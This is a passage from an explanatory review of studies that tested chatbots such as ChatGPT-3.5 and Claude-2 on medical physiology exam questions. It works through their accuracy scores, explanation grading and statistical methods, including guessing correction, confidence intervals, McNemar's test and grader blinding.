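# Testing language models on medical physiology exam questions: accuracy, explanations and comparisons between systems

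## Physiology questions and how chatbots are tested on them

Medical physiology is the study of how the organs of the human body work and how the body regulates them. It covers, for example, how the heart matches its output to exercise, how the kidneys retain salt, and how breathing keeps the blood from becoming too acidic. Medical schools teach it before the clinical subjects. Agarwal, Sharma and Goswami (2023), in *Analysing the Applicability of ChatGPT, Bard, and Bing*, argue that students who understand the normal mechanism can then recognise a diseased state and work out what a treatment should do about it.

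Since 2023, physiology teachers have given their exam questions to chatbots as well as to students. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a product that users talk to in ordinary sentences. It runs on a language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text so that it can produce text. Testing a chatbot takes only a teacher, some questions and a free account, which probably explains why there are so many of these tests and why most are small.

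### The parts of a question

Most of the tests use multiple-choice questions. The US National Board of Medical Examiners, or NBME (2021), sets out the usual vocabulary in its *Item-Writing Guide*. The stem is the text of the question, often a short case followed by a direct question about it. One of the options is the key, the answer that the examiners have marked correct. The other options are distractors. Here is a short invented example:

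> A healthy woman sits still and breathes fast and deeply for two minutes. Which of the following changes in her arterial blood is most likely?
>
> A. Carbon dioxide falls and pH falls
> B. Carbon dioxide falls and pH rises
> C. Carbon dioxide rises and pH falls
> D. Carbon dioxide rises and pH rises

The correct answer is B. Her lungs clear carbon dioxide faster than her tissues make it, and since carbon dioxide forms an acid in water, losing it makes the blood more alkaline. Option C should attract students who confuse over-breathing with holding their breath, and option A should attract those who understand what happens to the gas but get the chemistry wrong. Option D is probably too weak, and an examiner would want to rewrite it if no student ever chose it.

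The NBME advises question writers to cover the options and check that they can still answer the question from the stem alone. It also warns against negative stems ("which of the following is not"). Chatbots have often broken rules like these when writing questions. When Agarwal, Sharma and Goswami asked three chatbots for physiology questions in June 2023, all 100 of Bing's had a negative stem, and 54 of Bard's 110 included "all of the above" as an option.

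A recall question asks for one fact, such as the name for a rise in blood pH due to over-breathing (respiratory alkalosis), which a student could find in a single paragraph of a textbook. A conceptual question, like the one about the woman, requires the student to apply a mechanism to a situation. The difference affects scores. Candidates for the US medical licence were once tested in three wordings on the fact that a small child with nephrotic syndrome, a heavy loss of protein in the urine, most likely has the "minimal change" form. When the question stated the diagnosis, 99% of the strongest fifth of candidates and 90% of the weakest fifth got it right. When a short case replaced the diagnosis, the figures were 98% and 82%, and with a longer case they were 98% and 66%.

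An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing what kind of questions were asked. Questions that demand more thought from students are not necessarily harder for a chatbot. In *Are ChatGPT's knowledge and interpretation ability comparable to those of medical students*, Huh (2023) gave ChatGPT a parasitology exam. It correctly answered 17 of 32 recall questions, 20 of 32 interpretation questions and 11 of 15 problem-solving questions. The rise may be due to chance, but accuracy did not fall on the questions that required more reasoning. Contamination may also affect the results, because a model that saw a question and its answer in its training text may recall an answer that students have to reason out.

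### Core concepts

Conceptual questions in physiology draw on a small stock of general ideas, which teachers call core concepts. The hope is that students will carry an idea from one organ to another, so that someone who understands why blood flows along an artery can reuse the thought for air in the bronchi. The American Physiological Society lists fourteen in *The Definitions and Explanations of the 14 Core Concepts of Physiology*, adapted from a paper by Michael and McFarland. Banerjee, Ahmad and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Efficacy of ChatGPT in Solving Questions*, built their test of ChatGPT on five:

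- Homeostasis: negative feedback keeps the body's internal environment more or less constant, as when reflexes steady the blood pressure.
- Flow down gradients: ions, fluids and gases move because an energy gradient, such as a pressure difference, drives them against a resistance.
- Cell membrane: the membrane determines what enters and leaves a cell, and it helps to generate and receive signals.
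- Cell-to-cell communication: cells coordinate their work through hormones, nerve signals and direct contact.
- Mass balance: the amount of a substance in a compartment depends on the starting amount, the rate of entry and the rate of exit.

The over-breathing question is mostly about mass balance, with a little chemistry. Homeostasis is the broadest of the five, and Billman (2020), in *Homeostasis*, calls it the central unifying concept of physiology. Physiologists disagree about how to teach it. Kuang and Naik (2026), in *How should we teach homeostasis?*, object that teachers focus on single quantities, such as body temperature or blood glucose, and overlook the stability of the internal environment as a whole.

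The list itself is not settled either. The Australian Physiological Society's consensus list (AUPS, 2023) has seven concepts. Like the American list, it includes homeostasis, the cell membrane and cell-to-cell communication, but it uses "movement of substances" where the American list has flow down gradients, and it has no separate heading for mass balance. Sorting questions under the headings is also imprecise. Banerjee and colleagues put the diffusion of gases under cell-to-cell communication, though by the American definition it is a clear case of flow down a gradient. When a study reports a chatbot's score for each concept, some of the variation will come from how the teachers classified the questions.

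### The usual test

Teachers who test chatbots either write new questions or use existing ones. Agarwal, Goswami and Sharma (2023) wrote new ones for their 55-question comparison, *Evaluating ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude-2 in Answering and Explaining Conceptual Medical Physiology*. Gilson, Safranek and colleagues (2023) used questions from AMBOSS, a commercial question bank, and from the NBME's free practice material in *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)?* The teachers then decide on the answer key before testing begins, so that a persuasive reply cannot change what they count as correct.

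Researchers then paste the questions into the chatbot with an instruction, called a prompt. Agarwal, Goswami and Sharma told both chatbots to act as a medical college professor and to explain every option concisely. Early ChatGPT accepted only text, so Gilson and colleagues dropped any question with an image. Huh instead described the figures and tables in words, so the chatbot's exam differed slightly from the students'.

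The teachers conventionally score only the chatbot's first reply. They compare the chosen option with the answer key, and accuracy is the share of answers that match. Scoring sometimes takes judgement because a chatbot may not choose a single option. In Huh's exam, ChatGPT occasionally selected two or more options when only one could be correct.

Last, people who teach the subject grade the explanation. Each group seems to use its own scale, so the grades cannot be compared directly. Agarwal, Goswami and Sharma used 0 to 3, with 3 for an explanation that was clear, correct and comprehensive. Banerjee and colleagues used 0 to 5, and Huh sorted explanations into good, in need of revision, and unacceptable. Mondal, Dhanvijay and colleagues, in *Assessment of the Capability of ChatGPT-3.5 in Medical Physiology Examination*, went furthest to make the grading fair. They had ChatGPT's essay answers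 written out by hand, and five physiologists marked them by the same guidelines as the students' papers.

### Reading the numbers

A program that knows nothing will still get about a quarter of four-option questions right. Suppose it knows the answer to some share of the questions and picks at random on the rest. Then

score = known share + (1 − known share) × 0.25

and rearranging gives

known share = (score − 0.25) / 0.75

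A score of 25% therefore corrects to zero, 40% to 20%, and 80% to about 73%. In *Can Large Language Models Reason About Medical Questions?*, Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022) tested a small early model on four-option licensing questions. Its best score was 27.9%, which corrects to about 4%. For five-option questions, the formula uses 0.20 and 0.80 instead.

The correction formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random, which is not quite true. A solver who can rule out two wrong options has an even chance between the remaining two, and models do have this kind of partial knowledge. A medical expert on Liévin's team read 34 explanations that had led InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to a wrong answer, and found at least one correct step of reasoning in 59% of them. InstructGPT also chose option D disproportionately often, even after the researchers shuffled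 the options. The correction is most useful as a reminder that a score of 40% is less impressive than it looks, and it never changes which of two chatbots did better on the same questions.

A confidence interval accounts for chance in which questions were selected. If teachers repeatedly drew fresh sets of questions from the same pool and calculated a 95% interval for each set, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the chatbot's true accuracy on the whole pool. For a score near 50%, the interval extends about 31 percentage points either way with 10 questions, 14 points with 50, and 10 points with 100. The NBME tells examiners that a reproducible score typically takes 100 questions or more. *ChatGPT Knowledge Evaluation in Basic and Clinical Medical Sciences* (Meo, Al-Masri and colleagues, 2023) used 100 questions but divided them among ten subjects. Only ten covered physiology,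 too few to estimate ChatGPT's accuracy in that subject precisely. Pooling many studies narrows the interval. One meta-analysis, cited in *Assessment of the capacity of ChatGPT as a self-learning tool*, put ChatGPT's accuracy on medical exams at 61.1%, with an interval from 56.1% to 66.0%. The interval accounts only for the selection of questions, so a faulty answer key or a contaminated question set would shift the score without making the interval wider.

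Explanation grades raise the further problem that graders differ. Researchers usually report their agreement as kappa, which has the same shape as the guessing correction:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much graders agree beyond what chance would produce. If two teachers each accepted 80 of 100 explanations at random, they would agree on about 68. If they actually agree on 90, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.69. Agarwal, Goswami and Sharma, with three graders, reported values just above 0.8, which count as strong agreement. Graders who agree can still be wrong, since those with the same training can share a mistake. Huh, who graded alone, concedes that another parasitologist might have judged differently.

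### From medical benchmarks to physiology exams

Researchers were testing programs on medical exam questions well before ChatGPT. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, a large set of questions from professional board exams. The best method of the time got 36.7% of the English questions right. *MedMCQA* (Pal and colleagues, 2022) added about 194,000 questions from Indian entrance exams. In the July 2022 version of their paper, Liévin and colleagues reported that InstructGPT scored 46% on MedQA. By December they had reached 60.2%, just over the pass mark, with a related model called Codex, by generating 100 worked answers to each question and combining them. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and on 1 January 2023 Huh ran the first test of it on a course exam, which had 79 parasitology questions. ChatGPT got 48 right, against a student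 average of 71.8. In February Gilson and colleagues reported scores between 42% and 64% on four sets of licensing-style questions, and *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE* (Kung, Cheatham and colleagues, 2023) put ChatGPT at or near the pass mark on all three US licensing exams. Mondal's group tested it on physiology in March 2023, Banerjee's in May and June, and Agarwal's in late August. All three groups used the free ChatGPT-3.5, although GPT-4 reached 86.1% on MedQA that same year, so their results were already behind the best models when they appeared. In later work, *Performance of ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 in Solving Questions* (Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) covered the heart and circulation, and Prabhu, Prabhu and Holla gave ChatGPT and Copilot fifty case-based questions.

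### Picking, explaining and being fit for use

Accuracy directly measures only whether a chatbot picks the right option. How well it explains the answer and whether it is fit for a student or doctor to use are separate questions.

Correct answers tend to come with good explanations. In Huh's exam, 41 of the 48 correct answers had a good explanation, compared with 3 of the 31 wrong ones. But the explanations for the other 7 correct answers contained errors, and a student who checked only the letter against the key would have learned them. A reasoned tone doesn't help students spot errors either. Gilson and colleagues found a logical justification in all of ChatGPT's replies to 189 NBME questions, including the 74 it answered wrongly.

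ChatGPT far outscored the median student on multiple-choice questions but not on essays when Mondal and colleagues gave it both halves of a first-year physiology exam. It got 19 of the 20 multiple-choice questions right, while the median student got 12. On the essays, it earned 21.5 marks out of 40 and the median student earned 20.5. The graders complained of answers that were too basic and left out essential information.

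Kung and colleagues suggest that language models might assist with medical education and, potentially, with clinical decisions. A licensing exam score makes that worth investigating, but it doesn't show that the models are fit for either use. Under the NBME's rules, the question stem supplies every relevant fact, and the patient in it should ideally tell the truth, because print can't convey the signs by which a doctor judges an unreliable history. Real patients forget things, leave things out and sometimes lie, and doctors don't get four options to choose from. For teaching, studies would need to show whether students who study with a chatbot end up knowing more physiology, which the chatbot's own exam score doesn't measure.

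## A head-to-head test on new questions: ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude-2

In late August and early September 2023, three physiology teachers at Indian medical colleges gave the same 55 questions to two free chatbots, OpenAI's ChatGPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude-2. Claude-2 got 40 right and ChatGPT-3.5 got 26. Agarwal, Goswami and Sharma (2023), in *Evaluating ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude-2*, concluded that Claude-2 was better at answering and explaining, and recommended it for teaching. The study makes a good worked example because its design is close to the usual one and the published totals are enough to redo most of the statistics.

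### Writing the questions

The first author wrote 100 questions in July and August, ten for each of ten topics in the Indian national curriculum: general physiology, blood, nerve and muscle, the gut, the heart and circulation, breathing, the kidneys, hormones, reproduction, and the nervous system. National guidance for these questions, which resembles the NBME's, calls for a scenario in the stem and four options with one correct answer. The other two authors checked the content and suggested changes, and all three then agreed on 55 questions that they thought required reasoning. They kept all ten questions on the nervous system but only five on each other topic, so the nervous system counts twice as much as any other topic in the totals. With five questions on a topic, one answer changes the topic's score by 20 percentage points, so the scores can't be usefully compared by topic.

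The new questions are the study's main strength, because they limit contamination. The authors report that ChatGPT-3.5's training text ended in 2021 and that they started writing the questions in July 2023, the month Anthropic released Claude-2. Neither model can have memorised the answer key. The authors also ran the questions through Turnitin, a program that compares a text with existing documents, and found 4% similarity and no sign of AI-written text. Turnitin mostly matches wording, so a familiar textbook problem in new words would pass. Such overlap is hard for any examiner to avoid, because there is a limited number of ways to test whether someone understands over-breathing.

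### Asking and grading

Both chatbots got the same prompt, to answer as a medical college professor, and as usual only the first reply counted. The first author compared the chosen options with the key. All three authors, each with more than eight years of teaching experience, then graded the explanations:

- 0: incorrect or irrelevant, with no useful insight
- 1: some relevant information, but mostly incomplete and unclear, or with significant errors
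- 2: correct and relevant, but not thorough, or without a reason for every option
- 3: clear, correct and comprehensive, conveying a deep understanding

They averaged the three grades for each explanation and rounded to the nearest whole number, so a single grader who differs by one point doesn't change the result. For example, grades of 3, 3 and 2 average 2.67 and count as 3. The scale also combines correctness with completeness. An explanation loses one point for skipping a distractor, and a significantly wrong explanation scores only one point below a correct but thin one, although the second difference matters far more to a student.

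### The gap in accuracy

Claude-2 scored 72.7% and ChatGPT-3.5 scored 47.3%, with 95% Wilson intervals of about 60% to 83% and 35% to 60%. The textbook 95% interval, which is the observed accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works poorly for small tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of known accuracy and found that with 100 questions this interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. It also shrinks to zero width if a chatbot gets every question right. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which avoids both problems, or a Bayesian one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends Wilson for right-or-wrong scores.

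After correction for guessing, the scores fall to about 64% for Claude-2 and 30% for ChatGPT-3.5. By this estimate, Claude-2 answered 35 questions correctly without guessing and guessed on the other 20, getting 5 right. ChatGPT-3.5 answered about 16 correctly without guessing and another 10 by chance, so chance may account for more than a third of its correct answers.

The authors compared the two scores with a chi-square test. If the chatbots were equally accurate, the 66 correct answers should divide about evenly, with 33 each, and so should the 44 wrong ones, with 22 each. All four actual counts are 7 away from those expectations. The test squares each difference, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results:

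49/33 + 49/33 + 49/22 + 49/22 = 7.42

This matches the published figure of 7.424. If the chatbots were equally accurate, a value at least that large would occur about 6 times in 1,000, which is the reported P of 0.006. The two Wilson intervals just touch at 60%, but this doesn't mean there is no real difference, because the accuracies would be equal only if one chatbot were at the top of its interval and the other at the bottom.

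A small P value is also a poor guide to the size of the difference. Bowyer and colleagues give a simple Bayesian method that starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Applied to these totals, it gives a gap of about 7 to 42 percentage points and a probability above 99% that Claude-2 is the more accurate on questions of this kind. The range is wide because the test had only 55 questions.

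Many researchers would not have tested the difference between the two models. According to *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), the dominant practice is still to report one accuracy figure per model and declare the higher one better. Chandrahas reanalysed a public ranking of nine models on MMLU, a large multi-subject benchmark, and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

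### Pairing the answers

The chi-square test was not quite the right one because it treats the results as 110 separate questions, 55 for each chatbot, when both answered the same 55. For two systems tested on the same data, the review *TRIAGE* describes McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that one system got right and the other got wrong. Questions that both got right or both got wrong add equally to the two totals, so they don't show a difference between the systems.

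Let b be the number of questions that only Claude-2 got right, and c the number that only ChatGPT-3.5 got right. The statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

The totals fix the numerator, since b − c must equal 40 − 26, or 14. They limit the denominator, b + c, to between 14 and 44. It is 14 if ChatGPT-3.5 never succeeded where Claude-2 failed (c = 0, b = 14), and 44 if ChatGPT-3.5 correctly answered all 15 questions that Claude-2 got wrong (c = 15, b = 29).

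| Relation between the two sets of answers | Only Claude-2 right | Only ChatGPT-3.5 right | Statistic | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 right only where Claude-2 was right | 14 | 0 | 14.0 | 0.0002 |
| Errors unrelated | 21 | 7 | 7.0 | 0.008 |
| No question missed by both | 29 | 15 | 4.45 | 0.035 |

The correct row is probably in the upper part of the table. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argues that even unrelated models tend to do badly on the same questions, which makes a comparison between them more precise. In the paper's worked example, a correlation of 0.5 between two models' scores cuts the variance of the difference by a third. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes the same point with a gap of 10 percentage points, which is stronger evidence if both models took the same exam. The bottom row would require the two chatbots to have failed on completely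 different questions, which is hard to believe when both struggle with difficult physiology. The study's choice of test may therefore have understated its evidence.

The worst case becomes borderline with a continuity correction, an adjustment in some influential textbooks that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring. The statistic is then 169/44, or 3.8409, just below the 3.8415 needed for P = 0.05. But Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against the correction. They compared versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with no true difference, where a test at the 5% level should give a false positive at most 5% of the time. On average, the corrected version gave one 1.9% of the time and the uncorrected version 4.3%. The corrected test also misses more real differences. They prefer a "mid-P" version, which counts only half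 the probability of the exact result observed and whose false-positive rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios. For the worst case here, it gives a P value of about 0.036. Claude-2's lead therefore passes the conventional threshold on the tests that Fagerland and colleagues recommend, whatever the overlap between the two sets of answers.

Some of the remaining uncertainty comes from asking each question only once. A chatbot may choose a different option when asked the same question again. The intervals above already allow for this, but asking several times would have narrowed them. Miller shows that if question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to certain, averaging two replies per question cuts the variance of the score by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half. With only 55 questions, collecting more replies would have taken little extra work.

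### Equal medians, different explanations

Both chatbots had a median explanation grade of 2, but the reported difference between them was significant and favoured Claude-2 (P = 0.007). The lower and upper quartiles were 1 and 3 for Claude-2 and 0 and 3 for ChatGPT-3.5.

The study used the Mann-Whitney test. As *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies* explains, this tests whether a value picked at random from one group is as likely to be above as below a value picked from the other. It is often described as a comparison of medians, but in general it isn't one. Suppose one chatbot's explanations earn grades of 0, 0, 2, 2 and 2, and another's earn 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3. Both medians are 2, but if each of the first chatbot's grades is paired with each of the second's, the second chatbot is ahead in 16 of the 25 pairs, level in 9 and behind in none. *Statistics decrypted* also warns that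 two groups can differ significantly even when their medians are identical.

The lower quartile is more informative than the median in these data. ChatGPT-3.5's lower quartile was 0, which means that roughly a quarter or more of its explanations were rated, on average, as incorrect or irrelevant. Claude-2's lower quartile was 1, which is still a poor score. The two chatbots differed less at the top of the scale, where at least about a quarter of each one's explanations earned full marks. A teacher choosing between them would want to know the number of zeros, because a wrong explanation is more likely to harm a student than one that skips an answer option.

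The Mann-Whitney test, like the chi-square test, assumes independent groups. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test would have suited the design better because it uses the difference between the two grades for each question. Unlike the accuracy totals, the medians and quartiles are not enough to calculate a range for the paired test's result.

The three graders agreed closely. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, was 0.804 for Claude-2's explanations and 0.818 for ChatGPT-3.5's. This measure ignores the size of a disagreement, so grades of 2 and 3 count the same as grades of 0 and 3. The authors therefore also compared each grader's marks with the three-grader average, and most were within about half a point of it. Some of this agreement was probably easy to reach, because the graders had settled the right option among themselves beforehand and an explanation that defends a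 wrong option usually deserves a low grade.

### Authors as graders

The same three people selected the questions, agreed on the grading scale and graded the explanations, and they do not report being blinded to which chatbot had written each one. Such omissions are common. Of 142 studies with human graders reviewed in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, 41 reported blinding, 20 were unblinded, and most of the rest gave no information. *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool* (Ye, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) presents a checklist for the risk of bias in medical chatbot studies, which includes blinding because graders may hold opinions about a particular model. A study that does not report on blinding gets a rating of "unclear".

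Clinical trials provide the longest record of what happens when assessors know which treatment each patient received. Earlier reviews cited in *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* found that unblinded assessment could exaggerate a treatment's effect by 27% to 68%. A later meta-analysis, *The impact of blinding on trial results*, found the same tendency but rated the certainty as low for comparisons between trials and moderate for comparisons within them. However, people running a trial often hope that the treatment works, and it is less obvious which of two chatbots a physiology teacher would favor.

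Experiments with labels are more relevant here. Laupichler, Eigster and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, gave 145 medical students in Bonn 40 neurophysiology questions, half written by a specialist and half by ChatGPT, with author labels that were correct only half the time. Students rated the wording as worse when the label named ChatGPT, regardless of who had written the question. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated identical advice as less reliable and less empathic, but no harder to understand, when they believed an AI had been involved. By contrast, Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, found that five physicians' ratings of chatbot answers did not differ significantly with and without blinding (P = 0.90). This evidence is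 limited because the two rounds used different clinical problems, and the physicians had questioned the chatbots themselves in the unblinded round.

Graders who disliked AI in general would have given both chatbots in the Indian study lower grades. Only a preference for one chatbot would distort the comparison, and nobody knows whether the graders had one. The accuracy scores are much less open to bias, because the first author set the answer key in advance and checking letter answers against it leaves little room for opinion. I would give more weight to the accuracy scores, 40 against 26, than to the difference in explanation grades.

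Hiding the chatbots' names from the graders would have been feasible. In *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns*, three orthodontists graded answers from Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini without knowing the source. When they later guessed it, they were right 38% to 47% of the time, against 33% by chance. Blinding does not always work. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, graders could tell with 98.5% accuracy whether a system had looked up clinical guidelines, and in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, the three graders, who were also authors, reliably recognised ChatGPT's answers among those of physicians. Two general chatbots given the same prompt are probably harder to tell apart. In their June study of chatbot-written questions, Agarwal and colleagues had two physiologists choose the topics while the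 third did the prompting. The same division of labour in August would have let one author remove the names before the other two graded.

### How hard were the questions?

ChatGPT-3.5's 47% was well below its scores in other studies. Agarwal and colleagues cite 77% on physiology core concepts, from Banerjee's group, and 74% on basic medical science, from *ChatGPT Knowledge Evaluation in Basic and Clinical Medical Sciences*, which included only ten physiology questions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that their own questions were harder. That may well be true, but they had no student answers to check it against.

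Item analysis would have provided that check. It uses students' answers to work out how hard each question is and how well it separates strong students from weak ones. It can also expose a faulty key, because the best students will tend to agree on a different option. Expert judgement is a poor substitute. In the Bonn experiment, the specialist and ChatGPT wrote questions on the same 20 topics, and a neurophysiologist checked ChatGPT's for accuracy, yet students got 48% of the specialist's right and 77% of ChatGPT's. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they did no item analysis and that some questions may contain mistakes. Mistakes in the key would probably have narrowed the gap between the chatbots, since the one that reasons correctly more often has more marks to lose, so they would not easily explain a lead of 14 questions.

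### The case for recommending Claude-2

The authors recommend Claude-2 over ChatGPT-3.5 "to improve medical education", as a supplement to teachers. Their accuracy result supports choosing Claude-2 over ChatGPT-3.5, but no students took part, so the study did not test whether either system helps people learn. Claude-2 still got 15 of 55 questions wrong, and a student who did not already know the physiology would have had trouble telling which. Its score also depended on the material. In the only earlier study of Claude-2 on medical questions that the authors could find, it answered 54% of 858 nephrology questions correctly.

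The researchers left out GPT-4, OpenAI's stronger model at the time, because it was not free. Microsoft's Bing offered free access to GPT-4, but they excluded Bing too because two earlier studies had found it worse than ChatGPT-3.5 at physiology tasks. This is a reasonable way to choose among free products, but it means the study cannot rank the two companies' best models. Bing's poor results in the earlier studies also show that a chatbot's performance depends on more than its underlying model.

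Claude-2 was also hard to access. Anthropic offered it only in the United States and the United Kingdom, so the researchers used a free virtual private network (VPN), which routes a user's traffic through another country. They warn that free VPNs may not be secure. Claude-2 also stopped halfway through the questions, and they had to wait a few hours or pay to continue. An Indian student revising for an exam would have faced both obstacles, and might reasonably have preferred a less accurate chatbot that was available all evening, provided they checked its answers against a textbook.

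Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced both models with much stronger ones, so the scores are no guide to choosing a chatbot now. By April 2025, Agarwal, Sharma and Wani had moved on to six newer chatbots and to blood physiology questions that had been through item analysis (*Evaluating the Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models*, 2025). Later rankings compare still other systems.

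## Studies in which physiologists grade the explanations

Agarwal's group marked explanations from 0 to 3 and took off a point if a chatbot skipped a distractor. Other physiology teachers have used different scales, and an explanation can score well on one and badly on another. Later papers have quoted some of these marks as percentages, which readers can easily mistake for the share of questions answered correctly.

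### What the marks measure

In May and June 2023, Banerjee and colleagues asked ChatGPT-3.5 reasoning questions from six parts of the physiology syllabus. Three experts scored each reply from 0 (incorrect or irrelevant) to 5 (absolutely correct), and the reply's final score was the average of the three. The mean over 60 questions was 3.72. Replies on cardiovascular physiology scored highest, at 3.82, and those on endocrine physiology lowest, at 3.62.

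The paper also reports an "accuracy of 77%", which is the average of the median scores in the six parts (3.86) divided by 5. This is the share of the available marks that ChatGPT earned, not the share of questions it got right. A chatbot that scored 4 on every question would have an "accuracy" of 80% without giving one fully correct answer.

Later papers overlooked this difference in measures. Agarwal's group compared the 77% with ChatGPT-3.5's 47% on their own multiple-choice questions and suggested that their questions were harder, but some of the gap may come from the change of measure. In 2025 Banerjee and colleagues wrote that the 77% agreed with their new results, in which ChatGPT-4 gave an acceptable explanation for 77% of questions and ChatGPT-3.5 for 53%. The earlier 77% came from ChatGPT-3.5, so even if the measures were the same, the right comparison would be with the 53%.

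Some of the numbers in the 2023 paper don't fit together. The researchers wrote 82 questions and analysed 60, and the paper doesn't explain what happened to the other 22. The mean score is 3.72 when the 60 questions are grouped by part of the syllabus and 3.68 when they are grouped by core concept, but regrouping the same questions can't change their overall average. The standard deviations are also too small. In neurophysiology the middle half of the ten scores spans a full point, which is impossible with the printed standard deviation of 0.21. The printed figures may be standard errors. The paper reports significant differences between the parts of the syllabus, but the largest difference is 0.2 of a point and the P value is exactly 0.05, so it would be unwise to conclude that ChatGPT was weak in endocrine physiology.

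A different kind of scale rewards the way an answer connects ideas. Dhanvijay, Pinjar and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of Large Language Models (ChatGPT, Bing Search, and Google Bard)*, gave three free chatbots 77 case vignettes in July 2023. Two physiologists scored the written answers on the SOLO taxonomy (structure of the observed learning outcome), which comes from education research. It has five levels:

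- 0: the answer misses the point
- 1: it gives one relevant idea
- 2: it gives several ideas but leaves them unconnected
- 3: it connects them into one account
- 4: it extends that account to new situations

If the question is how the body responds to blood loss, "the heart beats faster" is true but belongs at level 1. A level 3 answer would explain that pressure sensors in the arteries detect the fall in blood pressure, and that nerves then speed up the heart and narrow the vessels, which raises the pressure again.

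ChatGPT-3.5 averaged 3.19, Google's Bard 2.91 and Microsoft's Bing 2.15. On respiratory cases, Bing scored 1.57, half of ChatGPT's 3.14. Bing's last place is surprising because it ran on GPT-4, but the scale may partly explain it. The researchers used Bing's "Precise" setting, which favoured short replies, and a short reply could be entirely correct and still score 1 or 2. Since the study did not count errors separately, it's hard to tell whether Bing got the physiology wrong or just said too little. Banerjee and colleagues left Bing out of their 2025 study because it used the same model as ChatGPT-4, a decision that Dhanvijay's results suggest was risky.

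The two physiologists agreed closely. The reported intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers rather than disagreement between graders, was 0.858 for ChatGPT and 0.975 for Bing. Judging from the published standard deviations, the graders typically differed by only about 0.15 of a point for both systems. ChatGPT's correlation was lower because its answers varied less in quality, which made the same disagreement a larger share of the variation.

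*MedExQA* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used a much coarser scale for questions from five health professions, including occupational therapy. A right answer scored 1 with a correct explanation and 0.5 with a wrong one, while a wrong answer scored 0 whatever the explanation. A chatbot that picked the right option and gave one true sentence in support would probably get full marks on this scale, 2 out of 3 from Agarwal's group, and 1 out of 4 on the SOLO scale. If it reasoned well until the last step and then picked the wrong option, it would score 0 in *MedExQA*, although a student might still learn something from the reasoning.

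### Right answers with poor explanations

Graders have to judge answers and explanations separately, and report every combination, to find out how often a right answer comes with a poor explanation. Banerjee and colleagues did this in a 2025 paper. In July 2024 they gave 30 four-option questions on the heart and circulation to the free ChatGPT-3.5 and the paid ChatGPT-4, and subject experts judged each explanation appropriate or inappropriate.

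| | ChatGPT-4 | ChatGPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, appropriate explanation | 21 | 15 |
| Right answer, inappropriate explanation | 4 | 3 |
| Wrong answer, appropriate explanation | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong answer, inappropriate explanation | 3 | 11 |

ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-3.5 gave 43 right answers between them, and 7 of these, about one in six, had an inappropriate explanation. With so few answers, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 8% to 30%. The proportion was similar in Huh's parasitology exam, at 7 of 48. The two versions had almost the same rate, 4 of 25 for ChatGPT-4 and 3 of 18 for ChatGPT-3.5. ChatGPT-4 produced more good explanations overall because it got more questions right, and there is no sign that it explained its right answers any better.

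Although the paper doesn't print the seven explanations, it reports that 4 of ChatGPT-4's 30 explanations (13%) were correct but covered only part of the faculty's answer. These are probably the four that the table counts as inappropriate. If so, they were incomplete rather than false.

The three wrong answers with good explanations would be worth a teacher's attention. A chatbot may have reasoned well and made a mistake at the end, but the question may also have two defensible answers, or the answer key may be wrong.

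ChatGPT-4 answered 25 questions correctly and ChatGPT-3.5 answered 18, but this lead is less secure than the paper suggests. The reported chi-square of 4.02 and P value of 0.045 are arithmetically correct, but McNemar's test would again have been the better choice. Its result depends on how many questions only ChatGPT-3.5 got right, which the scores by topic show was at most four. If it was two or fewer, the difference is significant at the 5% level, and if it was three or four, P is between about 0.05 and 0.07. ChatGPT-4 gave 23 appropriate explanations and ChatGPT-3.5 gave 16. The paper reports P = 0.05 for this difference, but the counts give 0.058. The abstract calls ChatGPT-4's explanations "substantially more appropriate", although the results section describes the difference as not quite significant.

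The abstract also lists ChatGPT-3.5's score on the scientific reasoning questions as 40%, but the table lists it as 20%. The table must be correct, because the eight topic scores add up to the published total of 18 only if ChatGPT-3.5 got one of those five questions right. Each topic had only three to five questions, so these percentages are weak evidence of how well a system handles a topic.

The questions were chosen with the help of standard textbooks, so both models' training data may have included similar ones. Not all of them test reasoning. The one question printed in the paper describes a man whose voltages in the three standard ECG leads add up to 4 millivolts, and the keyed answer is a normal heart. Answering it seems to depend on remembering the textbook limit for an abnormally high voltage.

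### A newer test and a doubtful key

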